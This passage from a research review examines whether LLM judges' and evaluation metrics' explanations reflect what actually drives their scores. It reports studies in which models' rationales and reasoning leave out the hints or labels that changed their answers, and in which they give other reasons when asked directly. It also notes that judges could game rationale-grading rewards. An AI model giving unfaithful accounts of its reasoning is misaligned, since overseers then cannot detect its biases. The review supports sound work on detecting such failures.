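Another of their experiments gives more believable values. When they padded one summary with redundant text, the distances for ordinary judges were 0.14 to 0.18, or cosines of 0.64 to 0.72. The higher figures may therefore measure something else, such as the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines.

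A second measure scores an explanation 1 if its embedding is closer to a description of the label-favoured side than to one of the opposite side, and 0 otherwise. Mistral-7B had the highest average, about 0.43, so fewer than half of its explanations were closer to the label-favoured side. These measurements are weak evidence that the rationales changed to suit the labels, although the rationales may well have done so. A judge can also reword an explanation without changing its reasons.

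### From an unmentioned label to an unfaithful reason

The case against the rationales in the label-swap tests has four steps:

1. The verdict changed when the researchers swapped the label and left everything else alone.
2. So the label influenced the verdict.
3. The rationale does not mention the label.
4. So the rationale is unfaithful.

The first two steps are sound when the shift is large and consistent. The last step assumes that a faithful rationale has to mention every influence on the verdict. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this mistakes an incomplete explanation for an unfaithful one. A few sentences cannot describe everything that happens in a large network, and "clearer and more complete" may be a true but partial explanation of the verdict.

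The evidence comes from models that reason in writing before answering multiple-choice questions. Adding a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" often changes the answer. Three small models did not mention the hint in their reasoning in at least 80% of these cases.

Zaman and Srivastava then generated 128 responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. If c of n responses mention it, that chance is

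1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, the result was close to 0.9 for 16 responses. They take the increase as a sign that the single responses were incomplete.

However, whenever a mention is possible, the chance of finding at least one rises with the number of responses. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. Someone who read a single response would still find no mention 87% of the time. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra responses made little difference for the small models.

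In another, more informative experiment, they took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the hint, but that did not mention it, and inserted it into a prompt without the hint. If this raised the probability of the hinted answer from 0.10 to 0.35, for example, the effect of the reasoning alone would be 0.25. For the professor hint, the effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning had therefore passed on part of the hint's influence and was not just a justification written afterwards. But someone reading it would still not know why the model had reasoned towards that answer.

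This defence cannot apply in the same form to the judges in the label-swap study, because they wrote their reasons after their verdicts. The label could still have changed how a judge read the text. The same story might have seemed stilted when labelled 1950 and restrained when labelled 2025. The judge's impression that the prose was stilted would then be a real cause of the verdict, and the label would be a cause of that impression. To test this, a researcher could have the judge rate only the prose under each label. If the ratings stayed the same while the verdicts changed, the judge's impression of the prose would not explain the change.

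According to *Thought Branches* (2025), a hint can also change how a model frames the question, affect how it weighs the evidence later, or add a slight bias throughout. The paper proposes restarting the reasoning at different points to see where the final answers begin to shift.

It is also harder to excuse an explanation as merely incomplete when someone has asked directly about the influence it leaves out. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning, for example that it should leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The model usually complied. When asked why Einstein was missing, Qwen3-235B gave the inserted reason 71% of the time and Qwen3-8B 14%. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, the rates fell to 18% and 1%. The models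 often gave other reasons instead, such as a wish to cover diverse fields.

These models were not acting as judges, and they may have seen the inserted sentence as separate from their own reasoning. But they had ample opportunity to mention it, so brevity does not explain why they left it out.

A rationale that doesn't mention the label is therefore incomplete, and the omission is important when the label reversed the verdict. The stated reasons may still be genuine, but such omissions are enough to make reading rationales an unreliable way for developers to find out whether a judge is biased.

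Mentions are hard to count. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to detect them and checked its output by hand. The model found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Their other results held when they kept only responses that contained no words from the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) also reports that the measured rates depend on whether Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.6-Luna does the grading.

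### Newer judges and more realistic cues

The judges in the label-swap study are old, and a bare statement that a story dates from 1950 is an odd thing to find in an evaluation prompt. A date may not be entirely irrelevant either, since a factual answer from 1950 could be out of date. (If that is why the judge marked it down, the rationale should mention it all the same.)

A more realistic cue is a note from an earlier reviewer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. These judges can inspect the agent's files, query its databases and run tests. Each judged a task three times without a note and three times with a note claiming that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

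The influence is explicit in some of the resulting rationales. In one case, the agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it ran similar checks and again found that the migration had succeeded, but failed the work, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." The explanation seems honest, even though the decision was poor.

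Other rationales replace the note with a new reason. One task required three distinct, non-empty text-editing macros. The judge confirmed that the macros met every stated condition, but lowered its completeness rating from 100 to 88 because two of them were not "meaningful", which the task did not require.

Brown and colleagues had three language models classify how the judges went wrong. In 67% of Sonnet's overturned verdicts and 75% of Opus's, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion before reversing itself. The figures are approximate, partly because Opus was also one of the three classifiers. They do not measure how often a rationale mentioned the note, so they cannot be compared with the older judges' acknowledgment rates.

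The same experiments suggest that requiring evidence may not be a general remedy. When Sonnet had to work out the task's requirements itself and cite a specific observation for each, the share of correct verdicts overturned fell only from 18% to 16%. A one-line warning not to trust earlier reviews reduced that share to 5%, but it also reduced how often a true note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. Tapwal and colleagues saw a much larger benefit from requiring evidence, but their judges had to finish their notes before scoring, and the texts they judged were nearly always tied.

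Simpler labels also affect newer judges. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) had language models score the same texts under different filenames, a natural place for author information. The judges slightly preferred human authors to language models. Context-specific effects were often stronger than this general preference and could hide it, so an average shift near zero is poor evidence that a label has no effect on individual scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) told judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, that another model's selection was their own, and reports that such labels bias judgments in both directions.

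### Naming a reason without relying on it

A model can also state a reason that makes no difference to its verdict. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested seven models on legal questions. When the prompt required them to name the statute or precedent behind the verdict, the models named the correct one in 67 to 100% of their responses. The researchers then replaced that authority with an unrelated one, kept the facts of the case the same, and read the verdict from the model's internal values. The verdict changed in at most 22% of cases in one collection and in 30 to 77% in two others.

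An unchanged verdict means that the named authority was not decisive, though a reader would naturally assume that the verdict followed from it. The verdict may still be right, because the facts may point to the same outcome under many laws.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports a similar test of models that match patients with clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the medical record so that the model's stated reasons no longer applied, then ran the model again. The decision changed in 65% of valid cases with GPT-4.1, 59.5% with GPT-5 and 48.9% with another matching system. A language model decided which edited records were valid and may have accepted some faulty ones.

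In the remaining cases, the model still rejected the output after the stated reasons for rejection were removed. The rationale may have omitted another reason, as with the refused benefit claims that Arunkumar studied, or it may have included one that never affected the decision. Restoring the stated conditions one at a time would not distinguish these possibilities, but asking the model for a new reason after each edit might reveal reasons that the first rationale omitted.

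The same approach works when a judge's stated reason for preferring an answer is that it is more complete. A tester can cut the extra content, rerun the comparison, and see whether the preference disappears. Unlike a label swap, which tests only an influence the researcher thought of, this edit tests the reason the judge gave.

### Why grading rationales rewards plausibility

Having another model grade the rationales is much cheaper than rerunning the judge on edited texts. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in one of two answers and asked seven judges which answer was better. When a judge chose correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether the judge's rationale identified the error. Claude's grades matched a human annotator's for 91.7% of 120 sampled rationales.

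That is a reasonable test of whether a rationale describes the answers correctly, but the grader sees only text. Suppose one judge detects the planted error and another picks an answer because its date is newer, and both write the same rationale, that the rejected answer contains a false claim. The two rationales must receive the same grade, although only the first reflects how the judge reached its verdict.

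On a set of difficult pairs, the grader approved 75% of GPT-4o-mini's rationales for correct verdicts, though the confidence interval runs from 25 to 100% because there were so few examples. Yet GPT-4o-mini chose the better answer in both orders only 14.8% of the time. An approved rationale could therefore name a real error even when the order of the answers had decided the verdict. Li and colleagues could test this by correcting the planted error. If the error had caused the preference, the preference should then disappear.

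Graders may also rate most explanations highly. In Arunkumar's study of refused requests, three language models gave 84 to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. Those ratings barely distinguished explanations faithful to the rules from unfaithful ones (AUC 0.54 to 0.56).

The problem gets worse if developers use the grades as a reward in training. A judge can then increase its reward by writing reasons that the grader scores higher, even if it still reaches its verdicts in the same way.

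Rewarding judges for mentioning labels could fail in a similar way. It might raise the acknowledgment rate while the labels continued to change verdicts, as they did for Qwen3 on ELI5. Researchers would have to measure again after training how much the labels shift verdicts.

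## Finding what a metric responds to by other means

Researchers can also study the metric directly instead of its explanations. They can collect thousands of scores and look for properties of the texts that predict them, or alter the numbers inside a model while it runs and see whether the score changes. Either approach can reveal an influence that highlighted words or written reasons would not show, such as the length of the text.

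### Regressing scores on four kinds of similarity

Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, used linear regression to find out what nine neural metrics respond to. For a reference x and a translation y, they fitted

score(x,y) = α × sem + β × syn + γ × lex + δ × morph + ε

where ε is whatever the formula leaves unexplained. The four factors are

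- sem, similarity of meaning, taken from human ratings of how well the translation expresses the meaning of the reference;
- syn, similarity of sentence structure, based on how many changes turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's;
- lex, word overlap, calculated as BLEU on single words so that word order doesn't matter;
- morph, similarity of grammatical form, the cosine between averaged word embeddings that Kaster and colleagues had adjusted to bring words with the same grammatical tags closer together.

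They put the score and all the factors on a common scale, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If γ is 0.61, a translation with one standard deviation more overlap, and the same values for the other factors, scores 0.61 standard deviations higher on average. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the whole formula accounts for. Four of the results for translations into English:

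| Metric | Meaning | Structure | Word overlap | Grammatical form | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| MoverScore | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.64 | −0.06 | 0.76 |
| BLEURT | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.37 | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

MoverScore matches token embeddings much as BERTScore does. BLEURT was trained on human ratings, and Sentence-BERT takes the cosine between two sentence embeddings. Overlap has a clearly positive coefficient for all nine metrics. For BERTScore, which its developers designed to recognise paraphrases, the overlap coefficient is more than twice as large as the coefficient for meaning.

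These coefficients depend on both the metric and the collection of texts. On a second collection, of simpler English sentence pairs, BERTScore's coefficient for meaning falls to 0.12 and BLEURT's rises to 0.62.

Noise in the human ratings also distorts the regression coefficients. Suppose a metric responds only to true meaning, which has a correlation of 0.5 with word overlap and 0.71 with the human ratings. A regression on the ratings and overlap then gives coefficients of 0.61 for the ratings and 0.29 for overlap. Overlap has no effect on the score, but it gets a positive coefficient because it reflects part of the meaning that the ratings miss. Noise could produce BLEURT's 0.30 in this way. BERTScore's 0.61 is harder to explain as noise, because overlap would have to follow true meaning much more closely.

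Leaving out an important factor can have a similar effect. Kaster and colleagues also studied metrics that compare the translation directly with the source. For Chinese to English, their factors accounted for only 30 to 39% of the variation in these metrics' scores. They then added another factor, the score each metric gives the same source paired with a Google translation. For a metric called XMoverScore, R² rose from 0.39 to 0.68, and the apparent effect of overlap shrank by more than half, with its coefficient falling from 0.40 to 0.18. The added factor comes from the metric itself, so it doesn't explain why some sources get high scores with any translation.

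Controlled texts can test sensitivity to overlap more directly. Kaster and colleagues had the metrics compare an original sentence with two alternatives. For "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California", one alternative was a paraphrase beginning "A 13-year-old is injured by a shark". The other kept the words but shuffled the nouns, producing "on dive lobster in California". Across 1,452 such sets, the metrics scored the shuffled versions clearly higher than the paraphrases.

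So these metrics penalise rewording more than scrambling. It is less certain that overlap is the cause, because the paraphrases also change the sentence structure and some of the scrambled sentences are still easy to understand. A second test used more serious changes of meaning, such as reversing which company had bought the other. On these 100 sets, the metrics tended to score the true paraphrase higher, although BERTScore and MoverScore favoured the false sentence more than Sentence-BERT did. The two alternatives also differed much less in overlap than in the first test.

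The regression did yield one useful prediction, that averaging metrics that respond to different things should improve agreement with human ratings. Averaging BERTScore with a metric that relies more on meaning improved agreement by 8% over the better of the two. Combining metrics with similar coefficients helped less and often made agreement worse.

### Simple features that rank systems as well as a metric does

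Some properties correlate with human ratings only because of which texts are in the test. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, define a spurious correlate as a property that correlates with human ratings in the usual test data but not in carefully constructed data. They call a metric spuriously correlated with such a property if, on the constructed data, the metric still correlates with the property but no longer correlates with human ratings.

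Their main example concerns two metrics, FactCC and DAE, that check whether a summary is consistent with its source article. The suspected correlate is density, roughly the average length of the passages the summary copies word for word. Copied passages are usually consistent with the article, but density cannot distinguish a consistent summary from an inconsistent one if both copy equally long passages.

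On summaries from 16 systems, FactCC had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings and 0.59 with density. For DAE, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. These correlations alone do not show that the metrics rely on copying. A perfect detector of consistency would also correlate with density. In addition, noise in the human ratings lowers any correlation with them, while density has no such noise.

However, the noise would have to be severe. Density correlates with the human ratings about as well as DAE does, at roughly 0.38. If the correlation of 0.76 between DAE and density arose only because both reflect consistency, at least three quarters of the variation in the human ratings would have to be noise.

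Durmus and colleagues then looked at pairs of systems and checked how often each metric ranked the better one higher. They repeated this for the systems that copy little and still received high ratings for consistency, where density should be of little help:

| Method | All pairs of systems | Pairs that copy little and are consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
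| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| FactCC rebuilt on another language model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The rebuilt version, trained to discard density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Guessing would give 50%. The systems in the smaller group are close in quality, so the human ranking is less certain, but this should push the results towards 50% rather than well below it. The group is also small, so a few systems could have a large effect.

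The last two rows are the most informative because they compare versions of one metric. Durmus and colleagues added a second network to predict density from the metric's internal values, and trained the metric to make that prediction fail. With the same data and underlying language model, accuracy in the difficult group rose from 27.7% to 59.2%, so the rebuilt FactCC had probably been relying too much on density and too little on consistency. The experiment provides less evidence about DAE, which they did not retrain.

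Replies in a conversation can be scored by length or by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model. Neither takes the conversation into account. On one collection, TopicalChat, a simple combination of the two still agreed with people's ratings better than any of the trained metrics did.

The correlations with length are less consistent. For USL-H, usually the best of the trained metrics, the correlation was 0.506 on PersonaChat and 0.359 on TopicalChat, but −0.208 on DailyDialog. A metric that simply rewarded long replies would have a positive correlation on all three. USL-H may instead respond to something that longer replies contain in PersonaChat and TopicalChat but shorter replies contain in DailyDialog. Lengthening replies without changing their content would better test whether length itself matters.

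### Metrics with information withheld

In 2024, Perrella and colleagues introduced three sentinel metrics, all trained on human ratings collected between 2017 and 2022. Sentinel-cand takes only the translation as input, another takes only the source, and the third takes only the reference.

A researcher has to think of density and length before testing for them. Training a sentinel doesn't require such a guess, because the sentinel learns whatever in the permitted text predicts the ratings. Its agreement with people therefore estimates how well a metric can agree with them without making the comparison that the task requires.

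*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) compares several measures of agreement on individual translations. It checks them using the sentinels, which a sound measure should rank low. On WMT's 2024 data, sentinel-cand ranked between 6th and 16th, depending on the measure. The source-only sentinel ranked 25th on three measures but 13th on the fourth, where its value was 0.262.

This sentinel gives every translation of a source the same score, so it cannot rank them. Its 0.262 can only come from comparing translations of different sources. Harder sources usually get worse translations, so the sentinel may be picking up on difficulty. Consistent with this, Slator's later *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* reports that newer source-only sentinels were the best of several methods at estimating how hard a text is to translate. LLM judges such as GPT-4o did poorly, in some cases worse than simple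 rules based on length.

A full metric could lower its score for a difficult source in the same way, and a list of errors would then wrongly explain part of the low score. A developer could check for this by correlating the metric's scores with a sentinel's. A high correlation would be a warning but would not show that the metric ignores the rest of its input, because both could have learned the same thing from similar ratings.

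### From a heatmap to an experiment

Research on an image metric shows how an explanation can be useful as the start of an investigation. Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, scores a program that generates images. It compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones, and a lower value is better. A network called Inception turns each image into 2,048 numbers. FID then compares the two sets of numbers:

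FID = |μᵣ − μ₉|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

μᵣ and μ₉ are the averages for the real and generated images. Σᵣ and Σ₉ are tables describing how the numbers vary together within each set, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. The formula doesn't refer to objects, but the numbers come from Inception, which was trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

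Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, made heatmaps of the areas in generated portraits to which FID is most sensitive. These areas were mostly outside the face and tended to coincide with the object Inception predicted, such as a seat belt or a bow tie. ImageNet has no category for faces or people, so the heatmaps suggested that FID depends on whether generated and real images contain the same mix of ImageNet objects.

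To test this, the researchers changed the mix of categories among the generated images without altering any image. If too many generated portraits fell into the category "seat belt", they discarded the surplus. Matching only the most likely category of each image lowered FID by about 10%, from 5.30 to 4.70 for portraits.

In a stronger version, they generated 250,000 candidates and calculated how often to draw each one so that FID would be as low as possible. They then drew 50,000 images with those probabilities. As a control, they also recomputed FID with other networks in place of Inception:

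| Network used to compute FID | Random portraits | Selected portraits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, trained on ImageNet categories | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet categories | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37% |
| SwAV, trained without categories | 1.42 | 1.24 | −13% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |

The selected portraits looked no better, although an improvement of 66% should be obvious to anyone looking at them. Visible faults were about equally common in the images with the highest and lowest weights.

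Some fall in FID was guaranteed, since the selection minimised it directly. The controls make the result convincing, because the fall was much smaller with networks that had not learned the categories. In another run, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues matched only which few categories Inception ranked most likely for each image. That alone lowered FID steeply, while matching categories from the middle of the ranking had much less effect.

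The weakness also affects real comparisons. Projected FastGAN, a generator trained with the help of an ImageNet network, reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2, but it produced more distorted faces and people preferred StyleGAN2. StyleGAN2 also scored better when FID was computed with CLIP. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following a single training run, but they are concerned about using it to compare generators of different designs.

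The same experiment would work for translation metrics. A developer who suspects that a metric favours long sentences could select the longer translations from a large pool and have people confirm that they are no better than the rest. If the metric still gives them a higher average score, the suspicion is right.

### Restoring values inside a judge

Activation patching moves the experiment inside the model. A researcher runs a judge on a good summary and stores its internal values. The judge then reads the same summary with an error in it, and this time the researcher replaces one internal value with the stored one. If the rating recovers, that value carried some of the information about the error. The effect is

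effect = (X patched − X corrupt) / (X clean − X corrupt)

where X summarises the judge's output, for example as its expected rating. Suppose the expected rating is 4.2 for the good summary and 3.0 for the damaged one, and restoring one value raises the latter to 3.9. The effect is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75, so that single value restores three quarters of the loss.

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, applied this to Themis and Prometheus, two judges trained from small open language models. Both have 32 layers and rate texts from 1 to 5. They used GPT-4o to insert one error at a time into summaries of news articles. Four types of error affected readability: wrong prepositions, wrong tenses, misspellings and jumbled order. The other four affected accuracy: swapped names, changed numbers or dates, pronouns that refer to the wrong thing, and negations or opposites.

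The results were similar for all eight types. The first few layers responded at the position of the changed word. Around layers 13 to 15, attention carried information about the error to the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its rating. This step took more layers in Prometheus than in Themis. The later layers then turned the information into a rating.

Vasava and Jiang used the logit lens to find where in the network the rating forms. This method treats the values at an intermediate layer as if they came from the last one and reads off the probability of each rating. For most of the network, these probabilities showed no settled rating. A settled rating appeared within a narrow band around layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus, and at the same depths with a second collection of shorter, more heavily rephrased summaries.

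The study includes only the pairs in which the error changed the rating. One reason is that it measures effects as a fraction of that change, so a small change can make noise look like a large effect. If the two expected ratings are 4.20 and 4.18, a chance shift of 0.01 counts as an effect of 0.5. But the selection leaves out the errors that the judge missed. A user who wants to know whether Themis notices changed dates would need those cases too.

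Vasava and Jiang conclude that the judges follow a structured procedure of comparing and routing information, rather than simply mapping surface features to ratings. The patching results are better evidence of routing than of comparison. A judge that checks each name against the article would carry information from the name to the rating, but so would one that had only learned which names look out of place in a sentence. Changing the article so that the swapped name becomes correct would distinguish the two. If the rating recovers and the same layers are responsible, those layers probably carry the result of a comparison.

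They also ran the tests on the language model that Themis was built from, before it was trained as a judge. It showed the same routing, and its rating settled at layer 28. Much of what they found may therefore reflect how such models produce any numerical answer. Training as a judge, however, weakened the direct influence of the earlier layers on the final position, and the rating settled two layers sooner.

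### Steering the score

A researcher can also push the model's internal state in a chosen direction instead of restoring a value. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, with cues much like the labels that judges' rationales omit. One cue was a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. The content of the answer stayed the same.

They recorded the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer when it has read the whole prompt, with and without the cue. From the differences, they estimated a direction v for each type of cue. Steering then replaces the hidden state h with

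h′ = h + α × v

where α sets the strength and direction of the push. Pushing forward made judges score clean answers as if the cue were present. Pushing backward brought the scores of answers with the cue close to normal.

Any large disturbance might change a score, so Xu and colleagues repeated the test with random directions of the same size. These shifted the score at most a tenth as much as the cue's own direction did. The direction for a different type of cue had an effect in between, so the directions are partly specific to a cue and partly shared.

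These controls establish that the direction is sufficient to move the score, but not that the judge normally uses it. The backward push does not show this either, because a push that raises scores can cancel a loss that had another cause. Xu and colleagues recognise this and claim only "interventional sufficiency".

The directions also help to predict failures. A simple classifier used how far the hidden state lies along them to predict whether a cue would lower the score by at least one point out of ten. Its AUC was 0.82 on three benchmarks it had not seen, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. The classifier had an advantage, because it had learned from examples of this judge's failures and the language model had not. Such predictions are useful for flagging doubtful scores, but like a regression they are based on association.

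### Preferences that do not reach the verdict

A judge's internal values can also contain information that would have improved its verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied this with LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial part contains pairs in which the more attractive answer is the worse one. Averaged over both orders of the answers, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the human label from a judge's internal values, reached 84.6% without any change to the judges.

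Much of this could come from length. On this benchmark the shorter answer is usually better, and always choosing it gives 79.9% accuracy. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% after training on shuffled labels. So the internal values contain information about quality beyond these nine features.

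The probe learned from human labels and may combine information that the judge never put together, so a correct answer from the probe doesn't show that the judge had computed the right answer and then given the wrong one. Mukherjee and Sitaram provide evidence that a preference can be read from the judge's internal values and that those values can influence the verdict. They leave open whether the judge used the preference when deciding. There was almost no correlation (0.06) between how early an intervention could change a judge's verdict and how much its probe improved on that verdict.

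Sometimes there is nothing to recover. Across eight benchmarks, the probes helped most where length alone predicted the human label and barely helped where it did not. They gave no advantage on two other benchmarks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

In their interventions on 41 judges, patching could first change a verdict, on average, a little over halfway through the network (0.58 of its depth), but the verdict became readable only near the end (0.91). The rating that settles at layer 26 in Themis may therefore have been largely determined earlier and only become readable there. The patching in Themis also suggests this, since restoring values at layers 13 to 15 already moved the rating.

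Removing a component gives better evidence than steering it about whether a judge normally uses it. If the judge relies on the component for a bias, removing it should shrink the bias. When Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off a few attention heads they had identified as carrying position bias, the bias fell by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by about half.

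For length, they found a direction in the hidden state and removed the component along it. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight bias the other way, so the removal may have overcorrected. Agreement with human labels did not improve, which suggests that length bias was not the only thing keeping the right preference out of the verdict.

Attributions were a poor guide to which components to remove. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked the judges' components with a common attribution method that counts only what each one adds directly to the output. The correlation between this ranking and the effect of switching each component off was only 0.31. About 82% of the biased effect was indirect, passing through later components before reaching the verdict, and this kind of attribution cannot trace indirect effects.
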